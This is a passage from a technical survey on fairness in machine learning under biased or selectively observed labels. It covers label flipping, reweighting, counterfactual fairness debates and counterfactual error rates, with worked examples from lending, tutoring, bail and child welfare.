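The unavoidable error must also be the same in both groups. Suppose it is 10% in group 0 and 20% in group 1, and half of each group is above the line. The best rule then has true positive rates of 90% and 80%, and equal opportunity excludes it because these rates differ. The problem is realistic, since the US credit scores that Hardt and colleagues studied were less accurate for minority groups.

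The theorem also fails if the wrong labels are concentrated among people with certain features. In the worked case, suppose half of the group 1 applicants on each side of the line live in one district, and underwriters labelled everyone there Y = 0. The overall share of qualified people with wrong labels is still one half. A rule that rejects the whole district and otherwise follows the line has a recorded true positive rate of 225/250, or 90%, so it satisfies equal opportunity. It makes 350 errors on the recorded labels, compared with 600 for the best rule, so training selects it. Yet it approves only 45% of the people in group 1 who would repay.

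Researchers who add artificial bias to data sometimes make it depend on the features. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) trains a classifier, then takes the people in one group who have negative labels and changes the labels of those with the highest scores to positive. The theorem does not cover label errors of this kind.

Sharma and Deshpande extended the theorem in several ways. They noticed that random flips multiply every group 1 member's chance of a positive label by 1 − f, which keeps the group's members in the same order. In the worked case, chances of 90% and 10% become 45% and 5%. The constraint in effect lowers the cut-off for group 1, and any cut-off between 5% and 45% restores the best rule.

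Real applicants can also have intermediate chances of repaying, so the exact cut-off matters. Sharma and Deshpande therefore let the model abstain on uncertain cases, such as applicants whose chance of repaying is between 10% and 90%. Training with equal opportunity then recovers the right decision for everyone else if the same two conditions hold and the best abstaining rule satisfies equal opportunity for the people it decides on. They also improve this result by allowing the unavoidable error to vary between people up to a maximum, but the best rule must still have equal true positive rates.

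Finally, real datasets are finite, so the constraint may work less well in practice than in theory. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, added known biases to synthetic training data and tested the resulting models on the original labels. When positive records were missing, a case in which the constraint works according to the theorem, simple regression models trained under equalized odds needed a considerable amount of data to recover the best rule. With smaller datasets and little to moderate bias, the constrained model did no better than an unconstrained one. It also performed poorly with the other types of bias they tried.

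### Reweighting the records

A lender willing to assume equal base rates can also correct for the biased labels directly by giving group 1's positive records more weight in training. In the worked case, 50% of group 0 and 25% of group 1 have Y = 1. If each positive record in group 1 counts three times, that group's weighted totals are 750 positive and 750 negative, the same even split as in group 0. Group 1's positives now outweigh its negatives by 675 to 275 above the line, and its negatives outweigh its positives by 475 to 75 below it, so unconstrained training finds the best rule. Blum and Stangl prove that this works whenever random flips are the only problem.

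Reweighting can fail when label bias and missing records offset each other. Suppose group 1 has 800 people, of whom 200 would repay, and the features predict repayment perfectly. Underwriters label half of those 200 as negative, and two thirds of the people who would default are missing from the data. This leaves 100 positive and 300 negative records. If 25% of group 0's records are also positive, reweighting gives every record a weight of 1. But half of the 200 people in group 1 who would repay are labeled negative, so accepting them and rejecting them give the same training error. Equal opportunity still recovers the best rule here, because rejecting everyone in group 1 would require rejecting everyone in group 0 too.

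Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, base their weights on a different model of the underwriter. They assume that the true labels satisfy some fairness criterion, and that the underwriter's labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the criterion is demographic parity, these assumptions imply that the underwriter multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group.

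For example, suppose the factor is 1/9 in group 1 and 1 in group 0. An applicant in group 1 with a 90% chance of repaying has true odds of 9 to 1. The bias reduces these to 1 to 1, so the applicant has a 50% chance of a positive label. An applicant in the same group with a 10% chance of repaying has about a 1% chance of a positive label. Weighting group 1's positive records nine times as heavily as its negative ones restores the true odds for both applicants. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels, although the weights also change how much each type of applicant counts.

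The factor is unknown in practice, so Jiang and Nachum's algorithm finds it by trial and error. It trains a classifier, measures how far the predictions are from satisfying the criterion, adjusts the weights and trains again. The method changes no labels or features, which they consider a legal advantage because a court might regard altered records as falsified data.

The two models of the underwriter are not interchangeable, because random flips reduce probabilities by a constant factor, whereas Jiang and Nachum's underwriter reduces odds by a constant factor. In the worked case, the true chances are 90% and 10%, and the recorded chances are 45% and 5%. A weight of 3 changes the recorded chances to 71% and 14%. These estimates are accurate enough for deciding whom to accept, but not for setting interest rates according to risk. Both methods also assume that the true labels satisfy a fairness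 criterion, so they would "correct" real differences between groups as well as false ones.

### Flipping labels in real datasets

Ceccon and colleagues flipped labels in real data to measure how much damage this does when nobody corrects for it. The table gives the gap in true positive rates, in percentage points, when different shares of the disadvantaged group's positive labels are flipped in training. The rates are calculated on the original labels. The last column shows how well the other features predict group membership, from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfectly).

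| Dataset and attribute | No flips | 20% | 80% | 100% | Group revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), gender | 8 | 21 | 52 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Adult (income), marital status | 36 | 43 | 62 | 63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, race | 17 | 21 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Crime rates, race | 33 | 39 | 62 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 0.68 |
| German credit, age | 7 | 10 | 22 | 25 | 0.79 |
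| NIH chest X-rays, gender | 1 | 9 | 40 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, skin type | 9 | 16 | 21 | 28 | 0.89 |

The gap grew most where the features reveal group membership almost perfectly. It changed little in COMPAS and Folktables, where they reveal much less. In Folktables, the true positive rate still fell for both groups, because a model that cannot tell the groups apart applies what it learned from the wrong labels to everybody. Removing features that reveal the group may therefore spread the harm from those labels instead of preventing it.

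Flipping 20% of the labels raised the gender gap in the Adult data from 8 to 21 points. In the worked case, unconstrained training still worked with up to 44% flipped, because everyone had either a 90% or a 10% chance of a positive outcome. Real datasets have many people whose true chance is between 50% and 62.5%, and for those in the disadvantaged group, flipping 20% of labels lowers the chance of a positive label below 50%.

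Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that with 20% of the labels flipped, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. Doing so reduced the gap in six of the eight cases, but the evidence is weak because in five of those six the change was smaller than its standard deviation across repeated runs. The exception was marital status, where leaving the group out also reduced the gap when no labels were flipped.

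### Matching the criterion to the type of bias

In Blum and Stangl's model, demographic parity permits the best rule when labels are flipped, and equalized odds permits it when positive records are missing. Anthis and Veitch found the same pattern when they studied counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a person's prediction would be the same if they belonged to another group. The statistical criterion equivalent to counterfactual fairness depends on how the association between group and label arose.

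**Measurement error.** The protected attribute affects the recorded label but not the true outcome, as when police bias affects which offences lead to a record. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity, because a counterfactually fair predictor uses only the part of the features that the protected attribute does not affect, and in this case nothing else connects that part to the attribute.

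Under selection on the label, both the attribute and the label affect who is in the data. For example, people with a disease are more likely to have laboratory tests, and so are wealthier people. Among people who have been tested, wealth and disease are associated even if they are unrelated in the population. A counterfactually fair predictor is related to wealth only through the disease, so its predictions are independent of wealth among people with the same disease status. In this setting, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalized odds.

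Under selection on the features, both the attribute and the features affect who is in the data. For example, people may choose a bank partly because of their finances and partly because of their group. The features determine repayment, so borrowers with the same fair score repay equally often in each group. Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to calibration here.

These equivalences depend on three assumptions:

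- The protected attribute has no causes in common with the other variables.
- Once we know a person's group, the only features that help to predict the label are those that the protected attribute does not affect. Anthis and Veitch call the association between group and label "purely spurious" in this case.
- Faithfulness holds, so no causal effects cancel out exactly.

The first assumption excludes the neighbourhood example, where a segregation policy influenced both race and residence. The second excludes cases where living conditions make one group sicker and sickness raises spending.

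Inferring counterfactual fairness from the statistical criterion depends on faithfulness. Anthis and Veitch suggest that developers could use existing tools for demographic parity to enforce counterfactual fairness when labels contain measurement error. But a developer who adjusts a model until its acceptance rates match may be creating the kind of cancellation that faithfulness rules out, a risk Kilbertus and colleagues warned about for designed predictors in general. Violating the corresponding statistical criterion is therefore stronger evidence that a predictor is unfair than satisfying it is evidence that the predictor is fair.

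Anthis and Veitch tested their results on the Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They invented a protected attribute, assigned it to half of the people, and let it affect those people's recorded race. They then biased the data in each of the three ways. Their fair predictor takes an ordinary model that uses the attribute, calculates its prediction for each person as a member of each group, and averages the two predictions, weighted by group size.

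The predictor behaved as expected. The table shows how far it was from satisfying each criterion, with zero meaning full compliance.

| Bias in the training data | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.001 | 0.091 | −0.816 |
| Selection on the label | 0.132 | −0.002 | 0.223 |
| Selection on the features | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

Only measurement error, where the labels themselves are wrong, left the fair predictor much less accurate on unbiased data than a model trained on unbiased data. In that case, the ordinary model was 80.3% accurate, the fair predictor 82.0%, and the model trained on unbiased data 86.7%, so counterfactual fairness closed only about a quarter of the gap. With selection on the label, the fair predictor was 86.6% accurate, slightly better than the model trained on unbiased data. With selection on the features, all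 the models were about 87% accurate.

The invented attribute affected only one feature, so the simulation tests the theory under favourable conditions. Averaging over the groups removes the model's direct use of the attribute, but the prediction still depends on the attribute if it affects other features the model relies on. *CAFP* (2026), which uses the same kind of averaging, proves exact demographic parity only for groups of equal size whose features are independent of the attribute. In its experiments on other data, averaging typically reduced the disparity without eliminating it.

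### Does counterfactual fairness amount to demographic parity?

Anthis and Veitch argue that counterfactual fairness matches demographic parity only in certain causal settings. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two match much more broadly. If they are right, building a causal model achieves little more than comparing acceptance rates would.

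They first show that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. If changing a person's group would never change the distribution of their prediction, then moving everyone in group 1 to group 0 would not change the distribution of group 1's predictions. If the background factors also have the same distribution in both groups, those predictions would have the same distribution as group 0's actual predictions, so both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same for the Berkeley case when sex and the other variables have no common causes, and notes that a valid test for demographic parity is then also a test for counterfactual fairness.

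The condition about background factors is essential. The lender that corrected incomes for religion but not region was counterfactually fair, yet it violated demographic parity because region was a background factor and a larger share of group 1 was rural.

The converse is the more controversial half of the claim. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and declare its output to be the person's background factor U. They then define a new predictor that returns U. Changing a person's group does not change U, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair in the causal model they have constructed.

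Silva replies that this confuses a mathematical construct with a real cause. Calling a number U does not mean it would have stayed the same if the person had belonged to another group. Silva's counterexample is a score that measures how many standard deviations a person's income is above or below their group's average. If incomes have a normal distribution in each group, this score has the same distribution in both, so it satisfies demographic parity.

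Suppose the average income is 50 in group 0 and 40 in group 1, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. Someone in group 1 who earns 50 has a score of +1. The score they would have had in group 0 depends on the correlation between the incomes that people would have in each group. If the correlation is 1, this person would have earned 60 in group 0, and their score would still be +1. If it is 0.5, they would have earned 55 on average, for an average score of +0.5. The predictor is counterfactually fair in the first case but not in the second. We can't estimate the correlation, because we can't observe the same person's income in both groups.

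Silva grants that demographic parity can imply counterfactual fairness in special cases, under strong causal assumptions. If income equals a group effect plus an error term that would be the same whichever group a person belonged to, any linear score that satisfies demographic parity depends only on the error term and is therefore counterfactually fair. But this result relies on the assumption about the error term, which an experiment could not confirm.

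Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they choose the causal model themselves. They also cite a result by Nilforoshan and colleagues that a predictor satisfying demographic parity may violate counterfactual fairness when the causal model is given. There is therefore little disagreement about the mathematics. Rosenblatt and Witter prove that there is always some causal model under which such a predictor is fair. An applicant would want to know whether it is fair given what actually determines incomes, and Silva is right on that point. The stronger reading has nevertheless spread, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites Rosenblatt and Witter as having established that demographic parity and counterfactual fairness are equivalent.

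Rosenblatt and Witter also compared algorithms on the law school data and two other datasets. Two simple methods for achieving demographic parity were fairer, more accurate and faster than three methods for counterfactual fairness. One of the simple methods rescales predictions so that every group has the same average and spread, which is almost the same as the score in Silva's counterexample. Silva objects that their version of Level 1, one of the three counterfactual methods, removed only the protected attributes, although Level 1 also requires removing everything those attributes affect.

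The simple methods also preserve the order of the original predictions within each group. Rosenblatt and Witter regard this as an advantage because it makes decisions more transparent, but it can be a drawback when labels are biased. For example, if underwriters misjudged only the members of group 1 who live in one district, those people stay at the bottom of their group after the rescaling.

Generali Lince and colleagues found in 2026 that their version of counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people of equal ability. If ability is independent of group, this is stricter than overall demographic parity. Suppose half of each group has high ability, and a college admits the high-ability students from group 0 and the low-ability students from group 1. It admits 50% of each group, which satisfies demographic parity overall, but at each level of ability it admits everyone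 from one group and no one from the other.

They use the equivalence to correct an existing model's predictions. Their method ranks each student among members of the same group with similar ability, then replaces the student's prediction with the average of the predictions at that rank across the groups. They prove a bound on the remaining unfairness that shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of students, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data. But they assume in the proof that the formula for a student's ability is known, and in practice the developer would have to estimate it from features such as homework grades. If teachers graded one group more harshly and the formula does not allow for this, the method compares students whose abilities are not really similar.

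## Criteria based on what would happen under a different decision

A correctly recorded outcome can still mislead if a past decision changed it, as when a student passes only because the school gave them a tutor. A model trained on such records rates similar students as low risk, and a school that relies on the model may stop tutoring them.

Let D = 1 if a student gets a tutor and Y = 1 if the student fails. Then Y(0) is whether the student would fail without a tutor.

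### The tutoring example

Mishler and colleagues use an invented school district to work out how this affects equalized odds. In group 0, the minority, 40% of students would fail without a tutor, compared with 20% in group 1. The district has been tutoring 60% of the students in need in group 0 and 40% of those in group 1. They assume that tutoring never causes anyone to fail and that the "intervention strength" is 0.5, meaning that tutoring prevents half of the students who would otherwise fail from failing.

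In both groups, a predictor flags 80% of the students who failed and 10% of those who passed, so it satisfies equalized odds. The table shows what happens to 1,000 students from each group.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail without a tutor | 400 | 200 |
| Passed because of a tutor | 120 | 40 |
| Failed | 280 | 160 |
| Flagged, of those who passed because of a tutor | 12 | 4 |
| Flagged, of those who failed | 224 | 128 |
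| Flagged, of all who would fail without a tutor | 59% | 66% |

If the district now tutors exactly the students whom the predictor flags, the share of students who need tutoring and get it falls from 60% to 59% in group 0 and rises from 40% to 66% in group 1. The predictor flags fewer of the students who need tutoring when past tutoring was more effective. If tutoring had always worked, it would flag only 38% of them in group 0 and 52% in group 1.

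The calculation assumes that the predictor treats rescued students like any others who passed, which is plausible if it predicts recorded results very well. A different predictor might be unable to tell rescued students from others in need, and flag 80% of students in need and 10% of the rest. It would detect need equally well in both groups, but its recorded false positive rate would be 22% in group 0 and 13% in group 1, so it would violate equalized odds. The arithmetic is the same as for randomly flipped labels, because tutoring turns 30% of group 0's positives and 20% of group 1's into negatives.

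The problem can arise even if a school assigns tutors without regard to group. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) describes a tutor who helps only boys. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor then has a higher recorded false positive rate for boys, because every boy who passes because of the tutor is recorded as a false positive.

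Coston and colleagues also tested the effect of enforcing ordinary equalized odds. In their simulated data, 71% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 received an intervention that cut the risk of a bad outcome by 90%. The original model's false negative rate, calculated from average scores and judged against Y(0), was 50% in both groups. Equalizing the error rates measured against recorded outcomes raised it to 58% in group 1 and 64% in group 0, so the adjustment did more harm to the group that had already received less help.

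### Three criteria and the outcomes they need

The simplest remedy is to replace Y with Y(0) in the statistical criteria, as Coston and colleagues proposed.

**Counterfactual equalized odds** requires equal error rates judged against the potential outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y(0) = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y(0) = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

In the tutoring example, the predictor must flag the same share of each group among students who need tutoring, and likewise among students who don't.

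**Counterfactual predictive parity** requires the potential outcome to be equally common in both groups among people with the same prediction:

P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 0, Ŷ = s) = P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 1, Ŷ = s), for s = 0 and s = 1

Each of these criteria uses only one potential outcome, and which one depends on the setting. Nilforoshan and colleagues apply the criteria to college admissions decisions instead of predictions, and use Y(1), whether an applicant would graduate if admitted. Counterfactual predictive parity then means that the same share of rejected applicants in each racial group would have graduated if admitted.

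**Principal fairness** needs both potential outcomes. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, require equal decision rates among people whom the decision would affect in the same way:

P(D = 1 | A = 0, Y(0), Y(1)) = P(D = 1 | A = 1, Y(0), Y(1))

In one example, a judge detains or releases people awaiting trial. Each person has two potential outcomes, one for each decision, which give four types of people, called principal strata.

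| Type | Offends if released | Offends if detained | Detained, group 0 | Detained, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 120 of 150 | 80 of 100 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 70 of 140 | 80 of 160 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 |
| Safe | No | No | 30 of 150 | 40 of 200 |

The judge satisfies principal fairness because the detention rates for the four types are 80%, 50%, 50% and 20% in both groups. But the judge violates counterfactual equalized odds. Among people who would offend if released, the judge detains 190 of 290 in group 0 (66%) and 160 of 260 in group 1 (62%), because a larger share of those in group 0 are dangerous.

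Imai and Jiang argue that a fair criterion should consider how the decision affects people, which Y(0) alone does not reveal. But principal fairness does not require the decisions to make sense. A judge can satisfy it by detaining, in every group, 80% of the people who would offend even if detained and only 50% of those who would offend only if released.

The two criteria coincide if nobody can offend while detained, which depends on what counts as detention. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) uses bail orders as the judge's decision, and people who pay bail can leave jail. Of the 219 people in its data with bail above $1,000, 31 committed a new offence.

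The greater difficulty is that no dataset contains both outcomes for the same person. Suppose 40% of students would fail without a tutor and 20% would fail with one. Tutoring might rescue 20% of students and harm none, or it might rescue 40% and cause another 20% to fail. Even a perfect experiment would give the same two failure rates in both cases. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) proves a general version of this limit. Without further assumptions about how the outcomes are related, the average of a loss that depends on several potential outcomes can be calculated only if the loss is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each involve one outcome. A penalty for every failure is additive, but a penalty only for not tutoring students whom a tutor would have rescued is not. *Triage Score* (2026) develops a risk instrument for additive losses and benefits.

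Imai and Jiang solve the problem by assuming monotonicity, which means that the intervention never makes things worse for anyone. In the example, this leaves only the first possibility. The assumption also rules out the "backlash" type, so their method could not correctly analyse the judge in their illustration.

In settings like these, Coston and colleagues prefer counterfactuals that change the decision over ones that change the protected attribute. Suppose a girl is likely to fail because parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. A school that predicts how she would have done as a boy might not give her a tutor, even though she needs one because of the discrimination.

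### Estimating the outcome nobody observed

Y(0) is missing for everyone who had a tutor. Mishler and colleagues estimate error rates based on it under three assumptions.

- **Consistency.** The recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the decision that the person received. This also means that tutoring one student does not affect another student's result.
- **No unmeasured confounding.** Among students with the same group, features and original prediction, whether a student had a tutor is unrelated to whether they would fail without one.
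- **Positivity.** Every kind of student had some chance of not getting a tutor. If the aim were to estimate both potential outcomes, every kind of student would need some chance of each decision.

The data cannot confirm the second assumption. It fails if teachers gave tutors to students because of troubles at home that are not in the file. Untutored students with the same file would then be less likely to fail than the tutored students would have been without tutors, so the method would underestimate the tutored students' need.

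The method fits two models. One predicts μ₀, the chance that a student fails without a tutor, and learns only from untutored students. The other predicts π, the chance that a student gets a tutor. The "doubly robust" formula combines them into a value for each student:

φ = μ₀ + (1 − D)/(1 − π) × (Y − μ₀)

For a student with a tutor, D = 1 and φ is μ₀. For a student without one, the formula adds the prediction's error to μ₀, scaled up so that untutored students also represent similar students who had tutors. Averaging φ over a group estimates the share of its members who would fail without a tutor.

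Suppose 100 students have identical files. Sixty had tutors, and 20 of the other 40 failed, so under the assumptions half of all 100 would fail without a tutor. The estimate is right if either model is right:

- If μ₀ is wrongly 30% but π is correctly 60%, the untutored students fail 20 points more often than predicted. The correction adds 0.4/0.4 × 20 = 20 points, which gives 50%.
- If μ₀ is correctly 50% but π is wrongly 50%, the prediction errors average zero, so their weight does not matter. The estimate is again 50%.
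- If μ₀ is 30% and π is 50%, the correction adds only 0.4/0.5 × 20 = 16 points, which gives 46%.

When both models are wrong, the remaining error is the product of their errors. For example, if the weights are 20% too small and the outcome model is off by 20 points, the estimate is off by 4 points. This helps with flexible machine-learning models, which often improve slowly as data accumulate. If each model's error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, the product shrinks with the square root, as fast as the error of an ordinary average. Neither model can correct for a missing confounder, though.

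The method estimates a group's counterfactual false positive rate as the sum of Ŷ × (1 − φ) divided by the sum of 1 − φ, and its counterfactual false negative rate as the sum of (1 − Ŷ) × φ divided by the sum of φ. All sums are over the group's members.

A randomized trial can provide some information about the missing outcomes without assuming that all confounders are recorded. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai, Jiang and colleagues randomized whether a judge saw a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. Clerks provided it for even-numbered cases. In the first 1,891 cases, the judge released about 75% of people without bail whether or not the score was available. The score appeared to widen an existing gender difference in the judge's decisions, as measured by principal fairness, but had no substantial effect on racial differences.

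The trial randomized the score and not the bail decision, so the researchers still had to assume there was no unmeasured confounding to identify the strata. They tested how sensitive the results were to this assumption. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) derives bounds that do not require it. Suppose 15% of all arrestees are released and reoffend when the judge sees the score, and 11% when the judge does not. Randomization makes the two groups comparable, so at least 15% of each would reoffend if released. In the group without the score, the judge must therefore have detained some arrestees who would have reoffended, and they make up at least 4% of that group.

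### Adjusting an existing predictor

Mishler and colleagues use these estimates to adjust a predictor that is already in use. Their method chooses four probabilities: the chance of flagging someone from each group whose original prediction was 0, and the same for those whose original prediction was 1. It minimizes

w⁺ × P(flagged and Y(0) = 0) + w⁻ × P(not flagged and Y(0) = 1)

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the costs of false positives and false negatives. The gaps in the two counterfactual error rates may not exceed limits set by the developer. The costs and gaps are all linear in the four probabilities, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. The adjusted predictor needs only a person's group and original prediction, which makes it suitable for commercial tools whose workings are secret.

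In simulations with 100 to 20,000 people, the adjusted predictor approached the best possible one faster with doubly robust estimates than with the outcome model alone. In another simulation, the original predictor had gaps of 23 and 40 percentage points. Removing them completely raised its error rate from 24% to 34%, which means about 40% more mistakes, though Mishler and colleagues do not regard this loss as substantial.

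They also applied the method to 5,278 COMPAS defendants, limiting both gaps to 5 points. Defendants who left jail within three days of arrest counted as released.

| Counterfactual error rate | COMPAS | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, black defendants | 43% | 39% |
| False positives, white defendants | 24% | 42% |
| False negatives, black defendants | 30% | 36% |
| False negatives, white defendants | 53% | 41% |

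The adjustment relabels 9% of high-risk black defendants as low-risk and 23% of low-risk white defendants as high-risk, both at random. The false positive rate for black defendants becomes 0.91 × 43%, or about 39%, and the rate for white defendants becomes 24% + 0.23 × 76%, or about 41%. The gap narrows mainly because more white defendants who would not reoffend get high-risk scores. Two defendants with identical records can get different results by chance.

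The original rates for white defendants are close to the recorded ones of 23% and 48%, so accounting for detention hardly changes ProPublica's findings. But this is weak evidence, because the analysis adjusted only for sex, age, prior crimes and the degree of the charge, and a judge knows much more than that. Mishler and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration and avoid strong conclusions about COMPAS.

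The method can also produce useless predictors, because flagging nobody and flagging everybody both satisfy counterfactual equalized odds perfectly. On child welfare data, with gaps limited to 1 point, it flagged almost nobody when false positives were weighted more than 1.5 times as heavily as false negatives, and everybody when false negatives were weighted more than twice as heavily as false positives.

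### The child welfare hotline

Those data came from the earlier study by Coston and colleagues, who examined over 30,000 calls to a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. For each call, staff decide whether to investigate the family. The recorded outcome was a new referral to the hotline within six months. The researchers trained an ordinary model on all calls, and a counterfactual model only on calls that staff had not investigated, to predict the risk without an investigation.

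The ordinary model looked better when judged against recorded outcomes. According to doubly robust estimates, the counterfactual model was better, and the ordinary model underestimated the risk for both black and white families because investigations had prevented some new referrals. The counterfactual model also looked poorly calibrated by race when judged against recorded outcomes, but well calibrated according to the doubly robust estimates. Coston and colleagues attribute this difference to black families having been more likely to be investigated, which lowered their recorded risk.

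As a separate check, the researchers looked at children whom social workers later placed outside the home, presumably the most serious cases. If each model selected half of all calls for investigation, which is about the county's actual rate, the counterfactual model would select 73% of these cases and the ordinary model slightly more than half. The AUC for predicting placement was 0.62 for the counterfactual model and 0.48, worse than guessing, for the ordinary model.

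The placement results are valuable because they do not depend on estimates of Y(0). But they depend on social workers' judgement, so they are better evidence that the counterfactual model finds serious cases than that it treats racial groups fairly. If social workers overestimate the danger in black families, a model that matches their decisions may overestimate it too.

### When the potential outcome is itself mismeasured

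Counterfactual equalized odds corrects for the effect of past decisions on the label, but not for errors in recording it. In the hotline example, Y(0) is whether someone would report the family again, not whether a child would come to harm. For COMPAS, Y(0) is whether police would arrest a defendant after release.

The earlier problem with biased labels therefore remains even if judges release every defendant and Y(0) is recorded for all of them. If police catch all the reoffenders in group 0 but only a random half of those in group 1, a useful predictor with the same true error rates in both groups violates counterfactual equalized odds. Enforcing the criterion would introduce bias into that predictor.

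Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, address both problems together. They distinguish the true potential outcomes, Y*(0) and Y*(1), from the recorded ones, Y(0) and Y(1), because a decision can change both the outcome and how accurately the label measures it. They found signs of this when they reanalysed the health-spending case. As a measure of medical need, high cost had a false positive rate of 37% among patients outside the extra-care programme and 64% among those enrolled. The false negative rates were 39% and 13% respectively. A likely reason is that enrolled patients receive closer supervision, which raises their costs whatever their need.

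For each decision d, let α be the chance that a true negative has a positive label, and β the chance that a true positive has a negative one. Then

P(Y(d) = 1 | X) = (1 − β) × P(Y*(d) = 1 | X) + α × P(Y*(d) = 0 | X)

If α and β are known, training can correct for them by changing the penalty for each prediction. Let L₁ be the usual penalty if the true outcome is 1, and L₀ the penalty if it is 0. Suppose α is 0 and β is 40%. The corrected penalty is L₀ for a record with a negative label and (L₁ − 0.4L₀)/0.6 for one with a positive label. A true positive has a positive label 60% of the time, so the average corrected penalty for true positives is (L₁ − 0.4L₀) + 0.4L₀ = L₁. The method also weights people who received decision d so that they resemble the whole population.

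Guerdan and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which they knew every potential outcome. The table gives each model's accuracy in predicting Y*(0) after training on 60,000 people.

| Model | α = 0%, β = 40% | α = 20%, β = 20% | α = 40%, β = 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects for neither problem | 54% | 55% | 47% |
| Has true outcomes but ignores decisions | 62% | 60% | 61% |
| Corrects for decisions only | 51% | 75% | 62% |
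| Corrects for both, with estimated error rates | 69% | 67% | 65% |
| Corrects for both, with known error rates | 74% | 73% | 75% |
| Learns from the true potential outcome | 77% | 77% | 77% |

Correcting only for decisions worked well when the two kinds of label error were equally common, because such errors do not move anyone's chance of a positive label across 50%. When all the errors went in one direction, as when police miss offenders but never arrest innocent people, this correction was barely better than guessing in one case. Correct labels were also not enough if the model did not account for the effect of decisions.

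The error rates usually have to come from outside knowledge. Guerdan and colleagues show that two suitable facts, called anchors, are enough to determine them for each decision. One possible anchor is that some people are certain to have the outcome, which gives β. Fogliato and colleagues tried this assumption on COMPAS. Another anchor is that some people have no risk of the outcome, so their rate of positive labels equals α. The overall rate of the true outcome can also serve as an anchor.

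If an anchor is wrong, the correction based on it will be wrong too. In data from a health insurance lottery in Oregon, the highest estimated risk of a chronic condition without insurance was about 85%. Assuming that the highest-risk patients were certain to have the condition would suggest that 15% of true cases had negative labels, even if every label was correct. The method performed poorly with this anchor but well with the overall rate and a zero-risk anchor. The researchers could check this only because they had the true labels and had added the errors themselves.

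The main limitation for discrimination is that the method lets α and β vary with the decision but not with the person's group or other features. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that fixed error rates are unrealistic in some settings, including the health-spending case, and suggest combining their method with corrections for group-dependent errors. A developer would then need eight error rates for two groups and two decisions. Their experiments also measured accuracy and estimates of average effects, but not gaps between groups.

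### Selective labels over repeated decisions

When labels are selective, a lender's next model learns only from people the lender has already accepted. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, study how repeating this process affects fairness. They prove that equal results among accepted people do not guarantee equal results in the whole population. Equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates across groups, is an extreme case because everyone accepted has a positive decision. The true positive rate among accepted people is therefore 100% in every group, however unfairly the lender treats the people it refuses.

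The lender could instead predict the missing labels, but the prediction errors then affect the fairness measure. When the aim is to compare how many people in each group would repay, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

measured gap = true gap + r₁e₁ − r₀e₀

where r is the share of a group that the lender refuses and e is the average prediction error among those people. In the earlier selective-labels example, 70% of both groups would repay, but underwriters refused 20% of group 0 and 60% of group 1. Suppose a model predicts that 30% of refused applicants in each group would have repaid. This is correct for group 0 but 23 points too low for group 1, where 32 of 60 would have repaid. The measured gap is therefore 0.6 × −23, or −14 points, although the true gap is zero.

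Their algorithm limits both the measured gap and an estimate of the error term. It leads the lender to accept some uncertain applicants, so that the people it refuses do not differ too much from everyone it has accepted in the past. In a simulation based on credit scores, where repaying raised a borrower's score and defaulting lowered it, the algorithm kept the average gap in true positive rates to 5 points or less. Methods that measured fairness only among accepted people had gaps of 30 to 41 points. In a simulation of school admissions, which compared how many students in each group would pass an exam, the algorithm's gap was 12 points, above its target of 5. Every other method also missed the target, including one with access to all the true labels.

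In this model, unlike in the tutoring example, the decision reveals the current label without changing it and affects only later outcomes. The model also assumes that every revealed label is correct. The simulation based on COMPAS, for instance, uses recorded reoffending as the true outcome.

The guarantee also requires that anyone the lender might refuse had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. A strict cut-off violates this requirement because the lender never observes repayment by people below it. Valdrighi and colleagues tested a milder violation by refusing everyone whose chance of acceptance was below 25%. The average gap in the lending simulation was still about 5 points.

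## Estimating causal criteria when causes are unmeasured

Nobody can assign race or sex at random, so any estimate of what a person's prediction would have been in another group depends on assumptions about what caused their features. Even a perfect experiment would not remove all of these assumptions, and unmeasured causes make further assumptions necessary.

### What the data leave open

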